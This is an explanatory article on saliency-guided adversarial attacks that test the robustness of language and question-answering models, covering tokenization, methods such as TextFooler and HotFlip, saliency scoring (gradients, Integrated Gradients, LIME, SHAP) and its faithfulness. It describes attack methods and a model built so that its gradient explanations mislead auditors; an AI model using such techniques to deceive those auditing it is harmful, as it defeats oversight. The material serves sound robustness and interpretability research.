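# Saliency-guided adversarial attacks for measuring the robustness of language-processing models

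## Adversarial text, saliency scores and question answering: the background

A saliency-guided adversarial attack tests a language-processing model by trying to make it answer wrongly. The tester gives each word of an input a saliency score, an estimate of how much that word contributed to the model's output, and uses the scores to decide which words to change, add or delete. How often this works is a measure of the model's robustness, which is how well it keeps answering correctly when its inputs vary in ways that would not confuse a human reader. Much of the groundwork dates from 2017 to 2021, when researchers worked mainly on question-answering systems and on classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews.

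### From text to numbers

A language model computes with numbers, so software has to convert the text first. It splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary from chunks that occur often, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has an ID number, and a lookup table maps that number to an embedding, which is a vector (an ordered list) of hundreds to thousands of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts, so "cat" ends up near "dog" and far from "democracy". Later layers then adjust each vector to the words around it. For example, "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but the later layers give it quite different vectors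 in the two sentences.

Byte-pair encoding is still the de facto standard for large language models, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), although some models read single bytes instead. Many of the older systems in the attack literature used whole words. Most attacks edit words, but a modern model assigns scores to tokens, so if a word is split into three tokens, their scores must be combined to get one score for the word. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) take the average.

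### Why text cannot be nudged

Adversarial attacks on neural networks became widely known through images. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text, reproduces a well-known example in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a pig. When someone adds a faint layer of noise, the classifier labels the result an airliner with very high confidence, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart.

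Finding such noise requires the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets more wrong. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gradient methods apply directly to images because the image domain is continuous.

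Attacks that rely on small gradient steps are hard to apply to text for two reasons. First, tokens are discrete. An attacker can compute a gradient for the embedding of "good" and take a small step, but the resulting vector doesn't correspond to any token, and the nearest token may be so far away that the gradient is a poor guide to its effect. Second, readers notice every edit, and a small edit can change the meaning completely. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the single token "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an attacker changes "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie", the classifier is right to change its verdict.

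*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) rejects the approach of replacing every word with a close neighbour in the embedding space. Although each step is small, the substitutions ignore syntax and the resulting sentences look odd. A word's neighbours also may not be synonyms, since opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts. For their own attack, Alzantot and colleagues first reprocess the vectors so that a word's nearest neighbours are similar in meaning.

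### Adversarial examples: oversensitivity and overstability

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model answers wrongly although the right answer is still clear to a person. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the condition for a classifier F and an original text X as

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim measures the similarity of the two texts and ε is the lowest similarity the tester will accept. The similarity function stands in for a human judge. What it ought to guarantee, on their account, is that people would still give the altered text the same label, that its meaning is the same, and that it reads as natural language.

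Attacks differ in how the altered text must resemble the original. Some keep the text looking nearly the same. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed one letter in a news item about Soweto, turning "mood" into "mooP", and the classifier's label changed from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Other attacks allow different words as long as the meaning stays the same.

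Jin's condition applies to only one of the two errors that matter for question answering. In an invented example, the passage reads "The museum opened in 1911 and moved to Harbour Street in 1954." A model is asked "In what year did the museum open?" and correctly answers "1911".

Changing "what" to "which" does not alter the question's meaning. If the model then answers "1954", it shows oversensitivity, which is changing the answer when the meaning has not changed. Changing "open" to "move" in the original question makes 1954 the right answer. If the model still answers "1911", it shows overstability, which is keeping the same answer when a change in meaning requires a new one. Jin's formula would not detect this second error, because the model's output does not change.

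Both errors occur in real systems. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence described a runner who "strives for the finish line", and the second stated that a runner wants to head for the finish line. The model correctly predicted that the second followed from the first. When they replaced "runner" with "racer" in the second sentence, the model labelled the pair a contradiction.

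The standard example of overstability, from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), is less obvious. Given a passage about American football, a system correctly answered that John Elway was the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then appended a sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. This resembles oversensitivity, because the system's answer changed although the correct answer was still Elway. Jia and Liang class it as overstability because they made the new sentence by altering the wording of the question until it described something else. A system that accepts the sentence as evidence has treated "37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" as if it were "38 in Super Bowl XXXIII".

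### What a saliency score is

A saliency score, or attribution, is a number saying how much one word contributed to a model's output on one input. There are several ways to compute it. The easiest to picture is deletion. Suppose the museum model gives "1911" a probability of 0.92. Without the word "year" the probability falls to 0.46, so "year" scores 0.46. Without "open" it falls only to 0.89, so "open" scores 0.03. The whole question might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

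| Word | In | what | year | did | the | museum | open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A person would call "open" one of the most important words here, because it alone distinguishes 1911 from 1954, but the model hardly uses it. An attacker can use such a table in two ways. One is to reword something the model relies on heavily, such as "what", and hope that the model then answers incorrectly. The other is to replace a word to which the model gives too little weight, such as "open", and expect the answer to stay the same.

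Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found a pattern of this kind in a system that answers questions about photographs. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the system correctly answered "very". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high scores. "Symmetrical" did not, and when the researchers replaced it with "spherical", the system still answered "very".

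### Access to the model

How an attacker can compute saliency scores depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can therefore compute gradients. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has this access. Customers of a hosted service normally have black-box access, which means they can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Each submitted input counts as one query.

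NIST defines white-box attacks more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well, and puts attacks with partial knowledge in a gray-box category between white-box and black-box. It considers black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. The worst case is usually more relevant for measuring robustness.

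Black-box access also varies. Some interfaces return a probability with each answer, and others return only the answer. Deletion scores need the probability, because without it a deletion has a measurable effect only when it changes the answer. One variant of Jia and Liang's attack makes no queries to the model and appends a distracting sentence that human workers have approved.

### Guided by importance, or using gradients

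An attack needs a rule for choosing edits because there are too many possible combinations to test them all. If each of W words has T possible substitutes, Yoo and colleagues count (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, or about 7 × 10^20 for twenty words with ten substitutes each. Ranking words by importance is one such rule and following a gradient is another. The two are easily confused, but an attack may use both, either or neither.

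In their attacks, Mudrakarta and colleagues score question words with Integrated Gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from an empty question to the real one. They then build misleading questions around the words that score too high or too low.

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, an attack that ranks words by importance without using gradients. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence falls. It then replaces words with synonyms, starting with the most important, until the prediction changes. Jin and colleagues note that an attacker with white-box access could find the important words simply by inspecting gradients.

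Guo and colleagues' attack uses gradients without ranking words. For each position in the text, it keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model an average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. These averages vary continuously, so the attack can use ordinary gradient descent. It adjusts the probabilities at all positions at once, with penalties for clumsy wording and for drifting from the original meaning, then samples real texts from them.

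Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered sentences, combines the ones that come closest to fooling the model, and makes further changes. It picks the word to change at random, favouring words with many close synonyms. The choice doesn't depend on how much a word affects the model's output.

Yoo and colleagues separated the two properties by holding the substitution procedure fixed and changing only the rule for ordering the words. They ran the same attack with words ordered by deletion score, by gradient size, and at random as a control.

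Whether HotFlip counts as saliency-guided depends on the definition, because it scores swaps rather than words. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position and picks the most damaging, so one calculation chooses both the position and the replacement. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, presents HotFlip as a prime example of the link between explanations and attacks.

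### Question answering and SQuAD

In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and must answer with a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. The standard dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented in *SQuAD*. It contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid workers read a paragraph, wrote questions about it, preferably in their own words, and highlighted the answers. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity", so the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

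Two metrics grade the answers, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives credit for overlap. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered bags of tokens and computes precision P (the share of predicted tokens that are in the reference) and recall R (the share of reference tokens that are in the prediction), and then

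F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Where a question has several reference answers the best score counts, and the dataset's F1 is the average over all questions.

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model returns "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Both predicted tokens are in the reference, so precision is 1. They make up two of the reference's four tokens once "the" is removed, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. When Rajpurkar and colleagues graded people's answers against one another, the scores were 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most of the errors were disagreements of this sort. Under exact match, an attack also counts as successful if its edit makes a model drop two harmless words from its answer, even though the new answer is still acceptable.

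Models passed the human F1 score of 91.22 on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). In March 2019 they also passed the human score on version 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer. High scores on ordinary questions have never guaranteed robustness. When Jia and Liang added their distracting sentences, the average F1 of sixteen systems of the time fell from 75% to 36%.

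Question answering can also draw on sources other than prose. In visual question answering, the model answers a question about an image. The VQA 1.0 dataset has 614,163 questions on 204,721 images. In table question answering, the answer comes from the cells of a table or from a calculation over them. A typical system translates the question into a short program and runs it on the table.

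## Why explanations help to build attacks, and how far they can be trusted

### Three arguments for using explanations

There are three separate arguments for building attacks from explanations, and each demands something different of the scores.

The most practical reason to use saliency scores is that they can save computation. An attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to a text, and the scores suggest which words to change first. For this to work, the scores only have to beat chance at identifying words whose replacement will change the output, and take less computation than they save. A scoring method could be quite wrong about how the model works and still be a good guide, as long as it ranks vulnerable words near the top.

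Another argument is that explanations can help to diagnose a model's faults. If a word that ought to matter gets almost no weight, as "symmetrical" did in the question about bricks, the tester can suspect a specific fault and test for it by swapping the word. This use requires much more of the scores. They must be faithful, which means that they reflect what the model actually relies on, and they must be faithful for the kind of change the tester makes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a family of interventions, such as hiding a word. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a set tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for them. So a score that comes from deleting words may be accurate for deletions but misleading for synonyms. A tester who relies on such a score when attacking with synonyms is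 assuming that it also predicts the effects of synonym swaps.

An attack can also test an explanation. Suppose the saliency scores imply that a model ignores a certain word. If the tester changes that word and the answer stays the same, the result supports the explanation, provided that the tester made the prediction in advance and also tried the same kind of edit on other words. If the answer stays the same whichever word the tester changes, the result is not evidence for the explanation.

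Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, turn this idea into a general test. An attack that succeeds leaves the tester with two nearly identical texts and two different outputs. The model's reasoning must have differed between them, Manna and Sett argue, so a faithful explanation should differ too. They compare the two word rankings with

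d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2,

where τ is a rank correlation. Identical rankings give 0 and reversed rankings give 1. Manna and Sett call the test necessary but not sufficient, and it is easy to see why, since a method that handed out scores at random would average about 0.5. They also avoid attacks that use gradients, partly because some explanation methods use gradients as well and the comparison with other methods could be biased.

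Explanations can fail to reveal an attack. In *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that change a model's prediction but leave its explanation nearly unchanged. In 65% to 73% of attacks on film-review classifiers, depending on the explanation method, changing about two characters per text was enough.

### A small example: full stops and commas

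San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022), in *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, built classifiers that decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They used Integrated Gradients to examine one BERT-based classifier on Finnish data, but the method took so much computation that they applied it to only five randomly chosen examples of each class. The highest-scoring tokens included the full stop and the comma in the answerable examples, and the question mark and the dash in the unanswerable ones.

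San Joaquin and Skubacz based their attack directly on the explanations. They took answerable examples that the classifier had labelled correctly, changed every full stop to a question mark and every comma to a dash, and ran the classifier again. Its confidence in the correct label fell for many examples, and for some it fell below 0.5, which changed the prediction.

Five explained examples per class can prove very little. Even if the model had relied on the full stop in all five, the pattern might hold for barely more than half of the class. If the true share were 55%, all five examples would still show the pattern about one time in twenty. Replacing every full stop and comma is also a heavy edit, since a passage can contain dozens of them. San Joaquin and Skubacz did not try swapping equally common characters with low scores as a control, so the drop in confidence may come from the amount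 of damage rather than from the marks they chose. They also removed the marks typical of one class and inserted those typical of the other in a single step, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. They report the drop as a histogram, without a success rate.

The experiment does establish that the classifier misjudges some passages when their punctuation changes. It leaves open whether the explanation had found the reason.

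### Testing whether scores are faithful

The usual test of faithfulness deletes the high-scoring words and checks whether the prediction changes. Manna and Sett list several objections to it, the main one being that a text with missing words may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the prediction may change because the text is odd rather than because a particular word is gone. Another problem affects some tests in which a word's score sets its chance of being kept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the text and can rate better for that reason alone.

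In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted the words with the lowest importance scores. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words left at the end should be the ones that matter. On SQuAD, questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words without changing the answer span the model chose. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People found the reduced questions much harder to answer. On a sample of 200 questions, crowd workers scored an F1 of 80.58 with the full wording and 31.72 with the reduced wording.

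Feng and colleagues attribute much of this problem to the model rather than to the scores. In one of their passages, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The model correctly answered a question about where the Broncos practised, yet "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word in the question, even though a person would need it most. Deleting the word hardly changed the model's confidence, so the low score was accurate. An attacker could use that score as a lead, replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" to see whether the answer changes. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to be uncertain about reduced questions. The average reduced question then grew to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, which supports their explanation.

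They also found that the scores shifted sharply during the reduction, even though each step removed only the least important word. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. This is a problem for attacks that edit several words, because the scores apply only to the exact input they were computed on. An attack that ranks the words once and then edits five of them uses outdated scores for the last four.

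### Predicting what a question-answering system will do

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) come closest to telling testers whether the scores on an unaltered input predict what the model will do when that input is altered. For SQuAD, they used Jia and Liang's distracting sentences on 276 questions, each with at least four such attacks. Their system had an F1 of 92.2 on ordinary questions and 68.0 on attacked ones.

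For each question, Ye and colleagues added up the scores of the proper nouns and numbers, such as "Florida" and "50". They used only the scores for the original text. They reasoned that a model that uses those words should not be misled by a sentence about something else, so if the sum was above a threshold, they predicted that the model would withstand every attack on that question. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 52.1% of the time.

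They ran similar tests on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Fifty questions asked whether two things share a property. Another 50 required two steps. For example, to answer what honour somebody's father had received, the model must first work out who the father is. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Basis of the prediction | SQuAD with distractors | HotpotQA, yes/no | HotpotQA, two-step |
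|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner outcome | 52.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| The model's confidence | 58.3 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| SHAP | 65.9 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| LIME | 67.7 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Best method that scores pairs of words | 70.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 |

LIME and SHAP run the model on many altered copies of the input and fit a simple linear model to the outputs. The method in the last row, which Ye and colleagues devised, scores the links between words, such as the link between a word in the question and one in the passage.

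On SQuAD, Integrated Gradients beats the model's own confidence by only 3.3 points. Even these figures are inflated, because Ye and colleagues set each threshold at the value that gave the best accuracy on the same examples. The HotpotQA figures are even less reliable, because there are only 50 questions and each one changes the score by two points. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 61.1 for Integrated Gradients on SQuAD and 68.3 for both LIME and SHAP, compared with 50 for guessing, so the scores carry some information about how the model will behave, but not very much.

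Explanations can mislead, as one HotpotQA example shows. The system correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and Integrated Gradients gave high scores to "documentary" in both descriptions. When Ye and colleagues changed one or both of these words to "romance", the system still answered "yes". Someone testing for overstability looks for important words with low scores, so they would have skipped the words that expose this failure.

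More recent work had similar results for features inside the model, rather than words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the attribution scores of 116 internal features with the measured effects of changing them. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the scores had a correlation of between 0.26 and 0.28 with the size of the effect, and they did not reliably predict its direction.

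### Changing the explanation and keeping the prediction

If the scores reflect what a model relies on, they should not change much when nothing important has changed. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces TextExplanationFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms to change the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. In one film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage". The classifier remained 99% confident that the review was positive, but the correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores fell below 0.2. Every model and explanation method tested was vulnerable.

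Their attack also chooses which words to replace by importance, and they tested how much this helps. Taking the words in random order made the attack only slightly less effective, but choosing synonyms at random left it little better than a fully random attack. The attack aims to change explanations rather than answers, so the result may not carry over to ordinary attacks. Still, it is a reason for caution about the argument from efficiency, because finding a good replacement can matter more than finding the right word.

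*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) measured how often small edits substantially change an Integrated Gradients explanation without changing the label. On 872 sentences from film reviews, misspellings did so for 86% and synonyms for 67%. Some of this is unavoidable, because the misspellings targeted the highest-scoring word, and Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that its score then spreads over the others. Manna and Sett mention the broader objection that the scores may shift because the model actually processes the new wording differently. Instability under rewording is therefore weak evidence that the original scores were wrong. It does confirm, as input reduction suggested, that the scores an attacker relies on may not hold after the first edit.

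Altering the model instead of the text gives cleaner evidence. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small extra network whose outputs are nearly uniform, so it barely affects the prediction, but whose gradients are very steep at words they chose. They then merged it with an ordinary classifier. The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of sentiment examples and on 98% of sentence pairs in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but its gradients were useless as an explanation. The share of cases in which the first word of the sentence had the highest gradient score rose from 8.3% in the original sentiment model to 99.5% in the merged one.

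Integrated Gradients was affected much less, rising from 2.2% to 2.8%. By design, it gives identical scores to any two models whose outputs agree on every input, and these two nearly agree. But the figure rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have flatter gradients before the merger. Methods that use only the model's outputs, such as LIME and SHAP, are unaffected by misleading gradients. These attacks require deliberate sabotage by whoever built the model, so the results are weak evidence of how often gradients are misleading by accident. Such sabotage matters most to an outside auditor, and Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different from one another as possible.

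### Where attacks leave their mark

Researchers can also use attacked texts to check whether importance scores point to the vulnerable words. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) built a detector for such texts. It ranks the words by importance, replaces the top twenty with a placeholder, one at a time, and measures how far each change moves the model's vector for the whole text. A small neural network then uses the rankings and measurements to classify the text as attacked or clean.

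Across three datasets, three attacks and two models, hiding a highly ranked word moved the vector about 1.93 times as far in attacked texts as in clean ones. When Tuck and Verma hid twenty random words instead, the ratio was 1.88. Attacked texts therefore seem to be fragile nearly everywhere, not mainly at the highly ranked words.

Rankings were much more useful for locating the altered words. In Yelp reviews where an attack had changed six words or fewer, ranking by gradient placed more than 80% of the altered words in the top twenty. Locating these words also helped the detector. On news items attacked with TextFooler, one version of the detector was 88.7% accurate with gradient ranking and 77.5% accurate with random words. For the two attacks that swap whole words, detection tended to be better when the ranking located the altered words better, with rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52.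 There was no such relation for DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

This is weaker support for guided attacks than it seems. TextFooler chooses important words to edit, so a ranking that finds those words is partly recovering the attack's own choices. Tuck and Verma also kept only the successful attacks and computed the rankings on texts that already contained the edits. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the same ranking, computed on the clean text, would have helped an attacker choose which words to change.

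### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A successful attack is valid evidence of a model's failure even if the saliency scores behind it were poor. If an edit leaves the right answer clear to a person and the model then answers wrongly, the model has failed, whether the tester found the edit through a faithful explanation, a misleading one or random choice. Poor scores can still lengthen the search and lead the tester to misidentify the cause of the error.

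A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or misleading scores may have led the attack to try the wrong words. Wang and colleagues saw misleading scores do this when they ran HotFlip, the gradient attack, on their models. In the original sentiment classifier, one swap changed the label for 31.7% of examples. In the model with misleading gradients at the first word, 31.4% needed two swaps, because HotFlip typically wasted its first swap on that word. With misleading gradients at common words such as "the" and "of", the attack became nearly useless, although the classifier was almost certainly no harder to fool, since its predictions had hardly changed.

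The same thing can happen to attacks that never look at a gradient. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, changed only how a classifier converts its raw score l for each class c into a probability:

p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T).

The temperature T is normally 1. Lowering it pushes the highest probability towards 1 without changing the predicted class. Yet the classifier's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

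Suppose, for example, that the raw scores of two classes differ by 2, and that deleting a certain word cuts the difference to 1. With T = 1, the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the word's deletion score is 0.15. With T = 0.05, both probabilities are so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 in single precision, and the word scores 0. TextFooler uses these probabilities to rank words and to choose among synonyms, so when they don't change, it has no basis for either choice. Raina and colleagues found that most of the apparent robustness disappears once the tester rescales the probabilities to a sensible range. They also found that some forms of adversarial training produce the same extreme confidence, so a tester can meet this problem in a model that nobody has tampered with.

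A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own. The evidence is stronger if the tester has checked the model's confidence, repeated the attack with saliency scores from a different method, and found that a search in random order does no better.

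## Computing a saliency score for each word

Most saliency methods compare the model's output on the real text with its output on an altered version, and they differ mainly in how they alter the text. Gradient methods consider a tiny change to a word's embedding, while deletion removes the whole word. Integrated Gradients starts from an uninformative input and gradually changes all the words together into the real ones. LIME and SHAP remove many different combinations of words. In the formulas, the text has W words, e_i is the embedding of word i, and F is the output to explain, such as the probability of the model's answer.

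### Gradients

Very close to the real input, even a complicated model behaves almost like a weighted sum, and its gradient supplies the weights. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) used this approximation to score words. The gradient has one component for each dimension of an embedding, so the attacker has to reduce hundreds of numbers to one. The usual choice is the length of the vector, the gradient norm:

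s_i = ‖∂L/∂e_i‖₂,

where L is the loss. This takes white-box access and one forward and one backward pass through the model, however long the text is.

The norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word but discards the direction. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, notes that this score cannot precisely predict an edit's effect. For example, replacing "good" with "fine" moves the embedding a long way in a direction that may hardly affect the output.

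Gradient times input keeps the direction:

s_i = (∂F/∂e_i) · e_i.

The dot product multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. A positive score suggests that the word supports the answer, and a negative score suggests that it counts against the answer. The amount of computation is the same. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this amounts to comparing the word with an embedding of all zeros. The score estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the slope stayed constant. If the output is flat at the real input, the estimate is zero, even if the output drops steeply once the embedding starts to shrink.

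### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with flat regions by averaging the gradient over a whole path. The user picks a baseline input x′ that should carry no information and moves from it in a straight line to the real input x. For component j of the input, which is one dimension of one word's embedding,

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα,

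where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral with m equally spaced steps:

IG_j(x) ≈ (x_j − x′_j) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1..m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_j.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) computes a word's score by summing the attributions of its embedding dimensions. The method needs the model's weights and m forward and backward passes, where m is the number of interpolation steps, regardless of the number of words.

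Integrated Gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.92 with the full question and 0.10 with an empty one, the scores of the question words must sum to 0.82.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how the method divides it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x1, x2), with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is smaller all along the path. Setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero, so an attacker who followed these scores would overlook x2, an equally good target. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution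 Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove uniqueness under different sets of axioms.

### Deletion and unknown-token replacement

Written as a formula, the deletion score from the museum example is

s_i = F(X) − F(X without word i).

Deleting each word in turn from a text of W words requires W + 1 runs of the model, one on the full text and one for each deleted word. A common variant replaces the word with the unknown token, a placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, or with the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to fill in during training.

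One variant, PWWS, multiplies a word's unknown-token score by the largest effect of any permitted substitute. The ranking then accounts for how much effect replacing each word can have, but the attacker has to try every substitute first. When Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with a large set of substitutes, PWWS used an average of 1,300 queries per review, compared with 344 for plain unknown-token ranking.

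Even plain deletion takes many queries on long texts. When the set of substitutes was smaller, the same attack took 189 queries with deletion ranking, 61 with random order and 55 with gradient ranking. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that switching TextFooler from deletion to gradient ranking cut its running time from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

The typical error of deletion comes from removing only one word at a time. If two words carry the same information, removing either one leaves the model's output unchanged, so both score zero.

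### LIME and SHAP

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes N copies of the text, each with a random subset of the words missing, and fits the model's outputs on them with a linear formula

g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_W z_W,

where z_i is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w_i are the saliency scores. LIME chooses them to minimise the squared error

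Σ_z π(z) × [F(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(X, z)²/σ²).

D is the distance between a copy and the original. Copies that keep most of the words count for more, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence decreases as D grows. LIME also limits how many words can have a nonzero weight.

LIME requires N runs of the model. It needs only the model's outputs and works even if the interface returns only a label. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes deletion as useless in that setting. LIME removes several words at once, which changes the label more often than removing one, and the linear fit identifies the words whose absence is associated with the change. *XAI-Attack* (Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues, 2024) uses both LIME and SHAP with labels alone.

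LIME's scores vary with the random sample, and they mean little if the model is far from linear even near the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest checking how well the linear formula predicts the model's outputs on the sampled copies.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and recording how much each word raises the output when it arrives. The score is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

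s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (W − |S| − 1)! / W!] × [F(S with word i) − F(S)],

where S runs over all sets of words that leave out word i. These scores also add up to the difference between the full and the empty text. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that no other linear scoring rule has this property and also meets two further conditions. Missing words must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context.

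An exact calculation needs 2^W runs, which is over a million for a text of twenty words. In practice the tester samples random orders, at about W runs each, or uses Kernel SHAP. This is LIME with the weighting

π(z) = (W − 1) / [C(W, k) × k × (W − k)],

where k is the number of words the copy keeps and C(W, k) is the number of ways to choose them. Lundberg and Lee showed that the linear fit then yields Shapley values. Sampling adds noise, and many of the copies are fragments unlike anything the model saw in training. The usual approximations also treat the words as independent of one another, which is seldom true of text.

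### Two words, either of which is enough

An example from Shrikumar and colleagues shows how the methods differ. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive if it contains "superb" or "gripping". Its output is F = min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 are 1 if the respective word is present and 0 otherwise. For a review that contains both words, F = 1.

At this point x1 + x2 = 2, which is past the level where the output stops rising. The gradient is therefore 0 for both words, and so is gradient times input. Deleting either word leaves the other, so F stays at 1 and both deletion scores are 0.

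Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together from 0, so the output is min(1, 2α). The slope for each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which averages to a score of 0.5. SHAP also gives each word 0.5, because the word added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each word is first in half of the orders. LIME's scores depend on how it weights the four combinations of the two words. If all four count equally, the fit gives each word 0.5. If the combination with neither word gets almost no weight, because it is too far from the original, both scores are close to 0.

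| Method | Score of each word | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 0 | Edits other words first |
| Deletion or unknown token | 0 | Edits other words first |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | Edits both words first |
| SHAP | 0.5 | Edits both words first |
| LIME | Between 0 and 0.5 | Depends on the weighting |

The zeros are correct for single edits, since replacing either word alone changes nothing. But they mislead an attacker looking for words that don't affect the output. That attacker would conclude that neither word matters and replace both, which would unexpectedly reduce the output to 0.

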